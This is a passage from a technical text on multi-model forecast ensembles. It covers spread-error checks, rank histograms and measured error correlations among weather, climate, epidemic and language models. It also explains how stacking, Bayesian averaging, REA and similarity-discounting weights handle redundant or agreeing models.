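A forecaster can also check whether the ensemble's spread matches its error over many occasions. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of the members around their average (dividing by K). *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives this identity for probabilities, but it holds for any numerical forecast. In the example, the average values are 2.2 = 3 − 0.8. The spread, measured by this variance, is therefore the reduction in squared error from averaging. It can't show how large the remaining error is unless the forecaster also knows how accurate the members are.

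The usual check is the spread–error ratio. Corrected for the number of members K, it is √((1 + 1/K)s²/MSE), where s² is the sample variance of the forecasts and MSE is the mean squared error of their average. If the truth behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the forecasts, the ratio is 1. For the five models it is √(1.2/2.2) = 0.74, and for fifty it is 0.71.

A ratio of 1 is necessary for good calibration but not sufficient, because a bias and an excessive spread can offset each other. Suppose five models share a constant error of +1.41 degrees and each also has its own independent error with a variance of 2. The mean squared error of their average is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, and the value predicted from the spread is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The ratio is therefore 1, although every model is 1.41 degrees too warm on average. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024)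 used the ratio as one of several tests before running an ensemble of 7,424 machine-learning weather forecasts. It was about 1 for all variables ten days ahead, when much of the error comes from the atmosphere's own chaos.

### Outcomes outside the whole ensemble

If the outcome behaves like one more member, it falls outside the range of the K forecasts with probability 2/(K + 1), which is 33% with five members and 3.9% with fifty. With t² = 2 and s² = 1, it falls outside the range 46% of the time with five members and 13% of the time with fifty. The outcome fell outside the range of the five-member Washington ensemble 71% of the time.

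The share of outcomes outside the ensemble's range should always be compared with 2/(K + 1), because it falls as members are added even when the forecast hardly improves. Going from five members to fifty cuts this share from 46% to 13%, but cuts the error variance of the average only from 2.2 to 2.02. The range of a very large ensemble may therefore contain nearly every outcome. Mahesh and colleagues chose 7,424 members so that the ensemble would reach about four standard deviations from the mean. At that size, an outcome should fall outside the range only about once in 3,700 cases, so the test needs a great many cases to be useful.

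The ensemble's range also depends on its two most extreme members. One erratic model, sometimes far too warm and sometimes far too cold, can widen the range enough to contain outcomes for which all the other models err in the same direction.

When the answers are categories, the equivalent is to count how often all the models are wrong at once. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were all wrong on the same 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item.

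### Rank histograms

A rank histogram uses the outcome's position among the forecasts on every occasion, including when the outcome falls inside their range. On each occasion, the forecaster notes how many of the K forecasts lie below the outcome, then counts how often each of the K + 1 possible ranks occurs. If the outcome behaves like one more ensemble member, the histogram is flat apart from chance variation.

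For the five models with t² = 2 and s² = 1, the outcome takes the six ranks 23%, 14%, 13%, 13%, 14% and 23% of the time, instead of 16.7% each. This U shape appears whenever t² exceeds s². A constant bias makes the histogram slope. For example, if the members are too warm, the outcome is usually below most of them. A dome means the members are spread too widely.

Histogram shapes are easy to misread. If all the models are too warm in winter and too cold in summer, the two sloped histograms combine into a U, and the forecaster may widen the ensemble instead of correcting the seasonal bias. Errors in the observations also push outcomes towards the ends of the histogram. A flat histogram doesn't prove that a forecast is good, since values drawn from the long-run climate also produce one.

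Moderate faults are hard to detect in small samples. Over 100 independent occasions, each rank should occur about 17 times, give or take 4, if the ensemble has no fault, so a fault that raises the expected count to 23 for the lowest and highest ranks doesn't stand out clearly.

### How large shared errors are in practice

Researchers have measured error correlations for several kinds of ensemble, most of them recently. The weather figures in the table come from *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten machine-learning weather models. The last column is 1/r, the upper limit on the effective number of models in an ensemble with average error correlation r.

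| Ensemble | Measured by | Average error correlation | Highest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate models, present-day temperature | Knutti and colleagues | about 0.25 or more (implied) | about 4 |
| Models of weekly COVID-19 cases | Dudley and Eisenberg | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Machine-learning weather models, 1 to 15 days ahead | Garg and colleagues | 0.51 to 0.60 | 2.0 to 1.7 |
| Different language models, numerical estimates | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.59 | 1.7 |
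| Repeated answers from one language model, numerical estimates | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The climate figure is the oldest and covers 22 models from the mid-2000s. Knutti and colleagues averaged increasingly large groups of models and measured the typical local error in present-day temperature. This error fell noticeably up to about five models and hardly at all after ten. More than half of the original error would have remained with infinitely many models, which corresponds to an average correlation between models' errors of at least about 0.25. For pairs of models from the same institution, the correlation reached 0.9. Averaging also removed extreme errors less effectively than small ones, which suggests that many models misrepresent the same processes.

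IPCC's *The Multi-Model Ensemble Approach* (2007) warned that climate models "share common systematic errors". One reason, according to *More accurate quantification of model-to-model agreement in externally forced climatic responses* (Maher, Power and Marotzke, 2021), is that many of the models share components and code, which can make projected changes look more statistically significant than they are.

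The COVID-19 figures allow a rough test of the formula. Between April 2020 and November 2021, 28 models contributed to the hub's evaluation. The median model's error was 0.87 times that of a baseline that repeats the latest observation. If 28 such models had independent errors, their average would have had a relative error of about 0.16. With a correlation of 0.60, they are equivalent to 1.63 independent models, and the expected relative error is 0.68. The hub's ensemble scored 0.66, and the best single model scored 0.67. The close match between the expected 0.68 and the ensemble's 0.66 is partly luck, since the scores are for forecasts of deaths and the correlations are for cases.

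Garg and colleagues tested their ten weather models on 30 starting dates, using the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up. The average error correlation between models was 0.51 one day ahead, 0.60 after seven days and 0.57 after fifteen. The researchers attribute the shared error mainly to the atmosphere's unpredictability, because models with very different designs made similar errors. Much of it must come from that source, but a correlation alone can't distinguish unpredictable weather from a fault the models have in common. About 40% of the error variance is specific to each model, so averaging the ten should still reduce the typical error by about 20% compared with a single model.

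These models clearly share some faults. Those trained to minimise squared error lose small-scale detail. All the data-driven models underestimated record-breaking extremes, and the further an event exceeded the record, the larger the underestimate. Garg and colleagues examined heatwaves in the Pacific Northwest and Europe and two severe cold spells in the United States. An average over ordinary dates does not reveal a shared error that appears mostly during such extremes.

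Errors in the reference data can also hide errors that models share. Machine-learning weather models learn largely from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made by combining observations with a physical model, and Garg and colleagues measured the errors against it too. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes a "clearly unphysical feature" in ERA5's near-surface temperatures and raises the question of whether models trained on ERA5 can learn to ignore the feature. If several models reproduced it, scoring them against ERA5 would not reveal their shared error.

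*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the language models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as forecasters on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training changed the correlation only to 0.78.

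The correlation between models' errors overstates how far the models share faults, because each error is the stated probability minus the same outcome of 0 or 1. For example, if each event has a true probability of 50% and forecasters estimate it to within about 10 percentage points, with independent estimation errors, the outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to every forecaster's error and the estimation error only 0.01. The forecasters' errors then correlate at 0.96, although none of them has made a serious mistake.

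Other evidence shows that some of the shared error was avoidable. All three models leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. On the questions that were probably not in the training data, their mean squared errors were 0.21 to 0.25, against 0.10 for the Metaculus community, though the human forecasters may have had newer information. In Douven's experiment, the plain average of 15 models had a mean squared error of 0.313 on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The models had no internet access, and averaging them could not supply information that none of them had.

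Newer models with access to relevant news still make similar forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions and found that the forecasts of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were close together, while those of Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting were further from the group. They measured how similar the forecasts were, so their results don't include error correlations. They also tested the effect of leaving models out of an ensemble. On a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones 100, leaving Grok 4 out of the best team of five forecasts lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1.

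## Whether a weight reflects skill or agreement

GPT-5 added little to Aitchison and colleagues' team of forecasters, probably because other models on the team made similar forecasts. A model's fitted weight likewise depends on both its accuracy and which other models are in the ensemble. It can also depend on whether the model's own error happened to offset the shared error, whether the fitting method deliberately rewards agreement with the other models, and chance.

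### Accurate but redundant

The forecast for Packwood in June 2000 shows how poorly a member's weight can reflect its accuracy. Three of the five members of the Washington ensemble started from analyses by the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), one from a Canadian Meteorological Centre analysis, and one from a US Navy analysis. The table gives the 48-hour forecasts in kelvins, each member's root-mean-square error over the 25 training days after bias correction, and the weights. The observed temperature was 292.6 K.

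| Run | Starting conditions | Forecast | Corrected forecast | Training error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVN | NCEP | 284.5 | 285.2 | 3.11 | 0.38 |
| ETA | NCEP | 290.6 | 291.2 | 3.17 | 0.27 |
| NGM | NCEP | 291.7 | 292.4 | 3.22 | 0.03 |
| GEM | Canada | 290.0 | 290.8 | 3.36 | 0.24 |
| NOGAPS | US Navy | 283.9 | 285.5 | 3.49 | 0.08 |

The NGM run was the third most accurate in training but had the lowest weight. The GEM run was less accurate but got eight times as much weight. Raftery and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the forecasts. The NGM forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with the AVN forecasts and 0.98 with the ETA forecasts, and both of those runs were slightly more accurate than the NGM run. The GEM forecasts had correlations of only 0.89 to 0.91 with the others, so they contributed more new information.

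The gap between correlations of 0.98 and 0.89 is larger than it looks, because all the forecasts follow the real changes in temperature. In a simulation that Raftery and colleagues matched to these data, the forecasts had a standard deviation of about 8.5 degrees. With that spread, two forecasts correlated at 0.98 typically differ by 1.7 degrees, and two correlated at 0.89 by 4.0 degrees.

On the day itself, the NGM run was the most accurate of the five, with a corrected forecast 0.2 degrees too cold. The AVN run, which had the highest weight, was 7.4 degrees too cold. The weighted average was 288.4, and equal weights would have given 289.0. One day is weak evidence of whether the weights were good, and the 90% interval contained the observation. The NGM run's weight stayed low throughout the test period, although its corrected forecasts were again the third most accurate.

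An exact condition on mixture and stacking weights explains such cases. At the best weights, the ratio of a model's density to the combined forecast's density, averaged over all past cases, is exactly 1 for every model with a positive weight and at most 1 for every model with a weight of zero. A model therefore gets positive weight only if it does well in cases where the combined forecast does badly.

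For example, take models A and B from the stacking example with three held-out cases, and add a model C that is almost the same as B but slightly worse in the second case.

| Model | Densities in the three cases | Average log score | Stacking weight | Weight without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.05, 0.25 | −1.86 | 43% | 44% |
| B | 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 | −1.71 | 57% | – |
| C | 0.10, 0.28, 0.20 | −1.73 | 0% | 56% |

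C has a better score than A but gets no weight, because its average ratio is 0.97. If the forecaster removes B, C gets nearly all of B's weight. So a good model can get zero weight when a slightly better near-copy is on the list.

Wilson and colleagues saw the same behaviour in the 16-member Canadian ensemble, which contained eight versions of each of two weather models. They warn that the weights are not directly related to the performance of individual models. If two members perform about equally well and neither adds much information to the other, the method tends to favour the better one and give the other almost no weight. They compare this to forecasters who choose a "model of the day" and reject the rest.

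### Entering the same model several times

Posterior-probability weights treat redundancy in the opposite way. Suppose the data support model A twice as well as model B, and both have the same prior probability. A's weight is 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds. Now suppose the analyst enters B four times, perhaps under four names, and again gives every entry equal prior probability. A's weight falls to 2/(2 + 4), or one-third. The data still favor A by two to one, but B now has four-fifths of the prior probability, which outweighs the evidence.

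The error comes from listing B four times, because Bayes' theorem requires mutually exclusive hypotheses and the four copies are one hypothesis. An analyst who noticed the copies could divide B's prior probability among them, which would return A's weight to two-thirds. The next section covers the harder case of models that are similar but not identical.

Mixture and stacking weights don't have this problem with exact copies. The density of the combined forecast depends only on the total weight given to the copies, so the best total is the same however many there are. Here are A's weights in the three-case example when B appears once and when it appears four times. The models have no parameters to estimate, so posterior-probability weights equal the pseudo-BMA weights given earlier.

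| Method | A's weight with one B | A's weight with four copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 20% |
| Posterior-probability weights | 38% | 14% |
| Stacking | 43% | 43% |

Hamill's weights, which are based on the size of past errors, also give a model more total weight when it is copied, because each copy has the same errors as the original and so gets the same weight.

Stacking keeps the forecast the same, but its individual weights can still be misleading. The four copies of B share 57% of the weight, and any split among them is equally good. If each copy gets an equal share, about 14%, a reader who compares that with A's 43% might conclude that A is much better, even though B has the better score.

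Yao and colleagues tested the effect of copies in their eight-candidate simulation, where the truth is N(3.4, 1). They fixed the sample size at 15 and added increasing numbers of copies of N(4, 1), the second-nearest candidate. BMA's weight shifted towards N(4, 1) and its log score on new data got worse, while the stacked forecast did not change apart from numerical fluctuations. With 15 observations, the expected log odds favor N(3, 1) over N(4, 1) by 1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. At those odds, five entries of N(4, 1) together outweigh N(3, 1). Yao and colleagues warn that a method that does worse as the list of candidates grows could be a disaster when the list contains many similar weak models.

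Everett (2021), in *Quantifying the Quark-Gluon Plasma*, describes the same problem for physicists who average models of collisions between heavy nuclei. In his thought experiment, nine of ten models are nearly identical because they share almost all their physical assumptions, and nobody has noticed. If all ten fit the data about equally well, the nine similar models get 90% of the weight and largely determine the prediction. For the tenth model to get half the weight, the data would have to support it nine times as well as each of the others.

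Copies matter most when data are scarce. Nine copies multiply the odds by nine, which adds 2.2 to the log odds. In the earlier example with truth N(0, 1) and candidates N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.6, 1), 40 observations add the same amount on average. Thousands of observations would usually outweigh the effect of nine copies.

The number of similar models is informative only if their developers reached the same assumptions independently. If nine research groups had done so, an analyst might reasonably consider those physical assumptions more plausible. But if the groups had inherited them along with a common piece of code, their number would reflect only how widely the code had spread. The analyst has to find out where the models came from, because a list of models doesn't show this.

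### When one error offsets another

Even with no copies on the list, the shared error affects the weights in an unexpected way. Suppose models i and j issue normal forecasts with the same standard deviation σ. On one occasion their errors are b + e_i and b + e_j. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favor of model i is

[(b + e_j)² − (b + e_i)²] / (2σ²).

Multiplying out the squares gives a b² in each, and these cancel, leaving

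[e_j² − e_i² + 2b(e_j − e_i)] / (2σ²).

If the two models' own errors are equal, the ratio of their densities is 1 whatever the shared error is. Posterior-probability weights, stacking weights and mixture weights with a fixed σ depend on the densities only through such ratios, so the size of the shared error has no direct effect on them.

The shared error b remains only in the term 2b(e_j − e_i), which favors the model whose own error opposes the shared one. Suppose model 1's own error is −1 degree, model 2's is zero, σ is 1 degree, and the prior probabilities are equal. The weights after one occasion are as follows.

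| Shared error b | Total error of model 1 | Total error of model 2 | Log likelihood ratio for model 1 | Weight of model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | +2 | +1.5 | 82% |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| −2 | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | 8% |

Model 2 has no error of its own, so it gets the larger weight when there is no shared error. With a shared error of +2 degrees, model 1 gets 82% of the weight because its own cold error cancels part of the shared warm one. If the shared error then changes to −2 degrees, model 1's cold error adds to it, and model 1 becomes the worse of the two. Keeping the 82% weight would make the average forecast 2.8 degrees too cold, compared with 2.5 for equal weights and 2.0 for model 2 alone.

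The weight of 82% is still reasonable, because model 1 was closer to the outcome, and relying on it reduces the error of the combined forecast as long as the shared error stays near +2. The danger is treating the weight as a measure of model 1's own quality and expecting it to hold in another season or region, where the shared error may have the opposite sign.

If the shared error varies randomly around zero, the offsets average out over many occasions, but they still make the weights a less reliable guide to which model is better. Suppose two models' own errors have variances of 1 and 1.5, so the first model is better. Its lead in total squared error grows by 0.5 per occasion on average. Without a shared error, the expected lead reaches twice its standard deviation after about 100 independent occasions. With a shared error of variance 2, this takes about 420 occasions, even though the shared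 error affects both models equally.

The bias correction in the weather method removes only the constant part of these offsets.

### Rewarding agreement on purpose

The methods described so far compare each model with what happened. Climate scientists who project temperatures for the end of the century have no outcomes to compare with. *From Many to One* (2021) describes reliability ensemble averaging (REA), which Filippo Giorgi and Linda Mearns proposed in 2002, as a method for this situation. REA also compares the models with one another.

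REA gives each model a weight with two factors. The first depends on the model's bias B_i, the difference between its simulation of the present climate and the observations. The second depends on the distance D_i between the change it projects and the weighted average change of all the models. With both factors counting equally, the weight is proportional to

(ε / |B_i|) × (ε / |D_i|),

where ε is the size of natural climate fluctuations. A factor equals 1 when the bias or distance is smaller than ε, so models gain nothing by being closer than natural variability allows. The distance depends on the weighted average and the average depends on the weights, so the calculation starts from the plain average and repeats until the numbers settle.

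Suppose ε is 0.5 °C and three models project warming of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 °C, each with a present-day bias of 1 °C. A fourth projects 5.0 °C and has a bias of only 0.5 °C. Using the bias factor alone, the fourth model gets 40% of the weight and the average warming is 3.92 °C. Including the distance factor lowers the average to 3.55 °C and cuts the fourth model's weight to 19% because it disagrees with the other three, even though it best reproduces the present climate.

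A model that disagrees with the others could be faulty. Tebaldi, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Projections of Regional Climate Change*, note that giving more weight to models that agree follows from assuming that the models are a random sample from a larger population of models. If that population is centered on the truth, a projection far from the others is more likely to be wrong than one in the middle. They also cite Nychka and Tebaldi's result that reliability ensemble averaging (REA) is a standard estimate of the center of a distribution with heavier tails than the normal curve. Such a distribution occasionally produces very large errors, so it makes sense to discount outlying values, much as a median does.

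Tebaldi and colleagues then turned the idea into a Bayesian model, which they applied to nine climate models and 22 land regions. They assume that model i's simulated present temperature X_i and future temperature Y_i scatter around the true values with a precision λ_i, the reciprocal of a variance. The estimated precision acts as the model's weight and is approximately

λ_i ≈ 2 / [(X_i − μ)² + θ(Y_i − ν)²].

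Here μ and ν are the weighted averages for the present and the future, and θ allows the models to be more or less precise about the future than about the present. The first square measures bias and the second measures distance from the consensus. Uncertainty in the precisions widens the final distribution. The distribution had several peaks in regions where models with small biases made diverging projections.

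Both versions are weak because they assume that the models scatter around the truth. If the models share an error, the consensus contains it too, so a model's distance from the consensus measures only the error particular to that model. A model whose own error offset the shared one would look like an outlier. If the true warming in the example were 5 °C, rewarding agreement would have halved the weight of the only model that was right. Tebaldi and colleagues acknowledge that one model might include a vital feedback that all the others ignore.

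Adding models that share an error can make the estimate worse. In the Bayesian version, the estimate of the present temperature is a weighted average of the observation and the simulations. Suppose the observation has ten times the precision of each simulation and every simulation is 1 °C too warm. The estimate is then 0.47 °C too warm with nine models and 0.90 °C too warm with ninety. The stated uncertainty also shrinks towards zero as models are added. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models* (2017) calls this implication "unsupportable" because all climate models share errors.

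Copies also affect REA in two ways, by taking weight directly and by moving the consensus towards themselves. If the model that projects 5 °C appears three times in the example, it becomes the consensus. The average warming rises from 3.55 to 4.75 °C, and the three models that were the majority now lose weight as outliers.

Xu, Gao and Giorgi (2010), in *Upgrades to the reliability ensemble averaging method for producing probabilistic climate-change projections*, dropped the method's agreement criterion and instead judged the models' performance on several variables. Nogherotto, Stocchi and colleagues (2020), including Giorgi, returned to the original formula and weighted 55 simulations of the European climate by both performance and agreement. The simulations came from different pairings of 8 global and 11 regional models, so many of them shared a model, and some of their agreement would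 be expected whether or not they were right.

Rewarding agreement is a reasonable way to protect against an isolated fault, such as a coding mistake in one of several independently built models. But when models share components, it mostly gives more weight to whatever the majority has in common. The bias factor is also limited evidence of skill, since Knutti and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's present-day error and the warming it predicted.

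### Tests for interpreting a weight

A forecaster can find out what a weight reflects by changing one thing at a time and fitting the weights again.

The first step is to compare each model's weight with its stand-alone score on the same held-out cases. If the models rank differently by weight than by score, as the NGM and GEM runs do, the weights depend on something besides accuracy. The comparison should use the score that the weights were fitted to. In the three-case example, counting how often model A beats model B would suggest a conflict where there is none.

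Removing the models most similar to a low-weight model tests whether it is redundant. If its weight rises sharply, as model C's does from 0% to 56% when B is removed, the model was good but redundant. If its weight stays near zero, it probably has little useful information. Removing the low-weight model itself shows how much it adds to the combined forecast. Without the NGM run, the CRPS of the Washington forecasts stayed at 1.62 degrees and the average log score at −2.55, so the four remaining runs already contained nearly all of its useful information.

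When a list contains families of related models, the forecaster should add up the weights within each family and then drop one whole family at a time. The total is usually more stable than the individual weights. In the Canadian ensemble, weight sometimes shifted from one member to a related one within a few days in summer, or a couple of weeks in winter. The member with the highest average weight in five-day forecasts also changed from winter to summer. In one-day summer forecasts, however, the eight versions of the newer weather model clearly had more weight as a group. Wilson and colleagues thought such patterns could help diagnose the models, but cautioned that even seasonal averages over about 1,800 cases might not be significant.

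A forecaster can test whether the method gives extra weight to agreement by entering one model twice, refitting the weights and adding up the two copies' weights. If the total is larger than the original weight, a model gets more weight when it is repeated, and any group of similar models in the ensemble probably has too much influence. If the total stays the same, similar models split a shared weight, so the forecaster should not compare their individual weights with the weight of a unique model.

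Refitting the weights on another period tests whether they reflect chance or offsets. The periods should not overlap, and each should consist of whole blocks of consecutive days because neighbouring days have similar errors. If the weights change between two periods with similar conditions, there are too few data to determine them. The sharp day-to-day jumps in the Canadian weights already suggested this problem.

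To look for offsets, one can sort the past cases by the sign of the average error across all models, which is mostly the shared error b, and fit the weights separately to the warm and cold cases. A weight that is high in one group and low in the other, like model 1's 82% and 8%, comes largely from the model's own error offsetting the shared error in the first group. These separate weights are useful only for diagnosis, because nobody knows in advance which sign the shared error will have in a new forecast.

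For a method like REA, the forecaster can also recalculate the weights without the factor for agreement. In the example, that raises the fourth model's weight from 19% to 40%. The difference between the two average projections, 3.55 and 3.92 °C, shows how much the result depends on assuming that the majority is right.

A low weight is a poor reason to discard a model until the forecaster has repeated these checks for every quantity of interest. Raftery and colleagues recommend looking at a longer period, other variables and other lead times before removing a member, because one that contributes little to temperature forecasts might be useful for other forecasts. Accuracy can also vary between variables, as it did for the NGM run, whose raw forecasts were the third most accurate of the five for temperature and the least accurate for sea-level pressure.

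## Discounting models that resemble one another

Exact copies of a model can share one model's prior probability. When models are only similar, the analyst has to decide how alike two of them must be before they count as one.

### Dividing prior probability among similar models

George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, proposes spreading prior probability evenly over groups of similar models instead of over individual models. Suppose a regression has ten possible predictors. The first is unrelated to the rest, and the other nine are nearly the same variable. The 1,024 possible regressions fall into four groups of nearly equivalent models: those with no predictors, the first alone, one or more of the nine, or the first with one or more of the nine. George would give each group a prior probability of 25%. If every regression gets the same probability instead, the one with the first predictor alone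 gets 0.1%, while the 511 that use only the near-copies get 49.9% in total. If the outcome depends only on the first predictor, the data then have to overcome prior odds of 511 to 1 in favor of the near-copies, and each further near-copy roughly doubles those odds.

George outlines several ways to build such a prior. The most general one needs only a measure of distance between models, such as how much their predictive distributions differ. Each model's prior probability is proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models get a third each. If the third model becomes nearly identical to the second, the first model's share rises to about a half and the other two fall to about a quarter each. If the data then support the first model twice as well as either of the near-copies, its posterior weight is 50% with equal priors and about 67% with the diluted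 ones, roughly what it would be if the near-copies were counted as a single model.

The sum-of-distances rule splits prior weight evenly between two groups but not among three. If two isolated models and a cluster of four form three equally distant groups, the rule gives the cluster 44% of the weight and each isolated model 28%. The cluster's share is lower than the 67% it gets from equal priors, but still too high, since an even split would give it 33%.

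A quicker method for regressions multiplies a model's prior by the determinant of the correlation matrix of its predictors, which is 1 when the predictors are uncorrelated and approaches 0 when they are redundant. For two predictors with a correlation of 0.9, the determinant is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so a regression containing both keeps about a fifth of its usual prior probability, before rescaling. But two regressions that each contain a different one of these predictors are also near-copies, and this method discounts neither. In a slower method that does discount them, the analyst generates random outcomes many times, notes which model of a given size fits best each time, and sets each model's prior probability to the fraction of times it fits best, so near-copies split the probability between them. This method has to compare every possible model, which becomes impractical when there are many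 predictors.

George advises against dilution when the aim is to compare two models, because their relative support should not depend on whether a third model is included.

### Skill and independence in climate ensembles

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects climate simulations from modelling groups around the world, many of which borrow each other's components. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) reports that more than a quarter of the models in the project's fifth phase, CMIP5, used some version of one atmospheric model. One entry had the same atmosphere, ocean, sea-ice and land code as another and added only a treatment of surface waves.

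Keeping one model per institution would not remove the overlap, because some institutions submit two quite different models, and different institutions submit models with much the same code. Tracing every model's ancestry would take enormous effort, and not all groups publish their code. Sanderson and colleagues therefore measured similarity from the models' output. They calculated the distance between each pair of 36 models from maps of temperature, rainfall, pressure and other variables, and compared these distances with those in 100,000 simulated sets of independent models. The real distances did not look like those of a random sample.

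The weighting formula that grew out of this work has a simple form in Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*. Let D_i be the distance between model i and the observations, and S_ij the distance between models i and j. Before rescaling so that the weights add up to one,

w_i = exp(−D_i² / σ_D²) / [1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−S_ij² / σ_S²)].

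The numerator of a model's weight shrinks as the model moves away from the observations. The denominator is roughly the number of models that count as the same model. It is 1 for a model with no close neighbours and 2 for a model with one exact duplicate, so each of the pair gets half the weight it would have alone. Repeated runs of one model also share its weight without special treatment.

The numerator has the shape of a normal likelihood, but the analyst chooses its width σ_D. A large enough σ_D prevents the collapse of weight onto one model that occurs in classical BMA.

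### Setting the two parameters

A very large σ_D gives every model the same credit for skill, and a very small one puts almost all the weight on the model closest to the observations. σ_S is the distance within which two models count as similar. If it is tiny, only exact duplicates lose weight. If it is huge, every model counts as a copy of every other, so all the denominators are equal and the discount has no effect.

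Knutti and colleagues applied the formula to September sea ice in the Arctic. They measured distance by the average and trend of ice extent from 1980 to 2013, and by the average and year-to-year variability of monthly temperature. To set σ_D, they treated each model in turn as the truth and predicted it from the others, a kind of test that a later section describes. The smallest value for which the 90% intervals covered the model treated as the truth often enough was 0.37. When they kept only one model per institution, so that closely related models would not make the test too easy, the value rose to 0.57, which would widen the projected ranges by about 20%. They used 0.37 because they thought 0.57 might be too cautious. They set σ_S to 0.5, which had little effect on the results.

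Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, needed one set of weights for many quantities in the Fourth US National Climate Assessment. They set the similarity parameter so that a model with no known relatives would keep nearly all its weight and each of n variants in a family would keep about 1/n of its weight. A value of 0.48 times the distance between the best model and the observations came close to this. On the same scale, a skill parameter of about 0.4 best matched the present climate, but 0.7 best predicted a model treated as the truth, with errors 9–10% smaller than without skill weighting. They chose 0.8 because smaller values made the projected ranges too narrow.

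This example uses the parameters from the sea-ice study. Models A and B are near-copies, 0.1 apart, and each is 0.3 from the observations. Model C is 0.4 from the observations and 0.5 from both A and B. The numerators of the weights are exp(−0.3²/0.37²) = 0.52 for A and B and 0.31 for C. A's denominator is 1 + 0.96 + 0.37 = 2.33, where 0.96 comes from B and 0.37 from C. B has the same denominator, and C's is 1 + 0.37 + 0.37 = 1.74. Dividing each numerator by its denominator and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives weights of 36% each for A and B and 29% for C. If A and B project 3 °C of warming and C projects 5 °C, the weighted average is 3.57 °C.

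| σ_D | σ_S | A and B together | C | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | – | 67% | 33% | 3.67 °C |
| 0.37 | No discount for similarity | 77% | 23% | 3.46 °C |
| 0.37 | 0.5 | 71% | 29% | 3.57 °C |
| 0.37 | 0.25 | 65% | 35% | 3.70 °C |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 3.21 °C |

If A and B were the same model, C would get 37% of the weight. With σ_S = 0.5, the discount moves C's weight less than halfway to that figure, because C also loses weight for being 0.5 from the others. A and B gain weight for their skill and lose it for their similarity, so the final weights are close to equal. Sanderson and colleagues also saw the two corrections offset each other in the assessment, where weighting changed the projected temperature and rainfall only moderately.

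The effect on Arctic sea ice was larger. Some models simulated almost no September ice today, while others projected more ice in 2100 than satellites observe now. The weighted models projected a faster decline, with nearly ice-free Septembers by 2100 under a moderate-emissions scenario. The range of the unweighted ensemble was too wide to be conclusive.

### Recent use and criticism

Equal weighting is still the usual practice, despite what *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) describes as growing evidence against it. According to the paper, schemes like these show promise in particular applications, but there is no consensus on how observations of today's climate should constrain future projections more broadly.

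The weights depend on which measurements the analyst picks, so Knutti and colleagues recommend using a separate set of weights for each quantity and reporting the unweighted result beside the weighted one. If the measurements turn out to be irrelevant, the weights are effectively random, which does little harm in a large ensemble but can matter in a small one.

Others would avoid weights. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) quotes the statement in the 2021 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that "no universal, robust method" for weighting a multi-model ensemble is available, and describes an alternative called minimax regret. The analyst calculates each policy's regret under each climate model, which is how much worse it would be than the best policy under that model, then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Duplicating a model doesn't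 change the choice, because the copy gives each policy the same regret as the original. However, a single bad model can determine the choice, and an outcome outside the range of all the models has no influence on it.

*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) lists several variants of the formula. One measures similarity only in simulations of the past. Another also includes similarity in the projected changes, so that models with similar projections don't dominate. Reliability ensemble averaging does the reverse and gives more weight to models whose projections agree. It treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, while the second variant treats it as evidence of duplication, and the projections alone can't show which is right.

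Some applications apply only part of the correction. *Amazon Dry Season Will Lengthen Under Future Climate* weights models by how well they reproduce the observed water balance and adjusts for the number of runs each model supplies. Its formula has no term for similarity between models, so it would not discount two models that run the same code under different names.

*A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) applies the idea to scenarios of future emissions, which are also an unplanned collection. Deciding what the weights should represent is difficult there. A pollster can correct a sample with too few young people because the age distribution of the population is known, but as *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* points out, nobody knows the corresponding population for scenarios. It could be every published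 scenario or every plausible one, including those nobody has modelled.

### Several models adequate at once

Olson, An and colleagues (2019), in *A novel method to test non-exclusive hypotheses applied to Arctic ice projections*, show that BMA's assumption of mutually exclusive models suits climate models poorly. If climate scientists learned that one version of a French model was correct, they would have more confidence in a closely related model, but BMA would require that model's probability to drop to zero.

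They replace "true" with "adequate for a particular purpose", meaning close enough to reality within some tolerance. Several models can be adequate together, so the formula has to correct for the overlaps. For two models, with M_k now meaning that model k is adequate, the corrected law of total probability is

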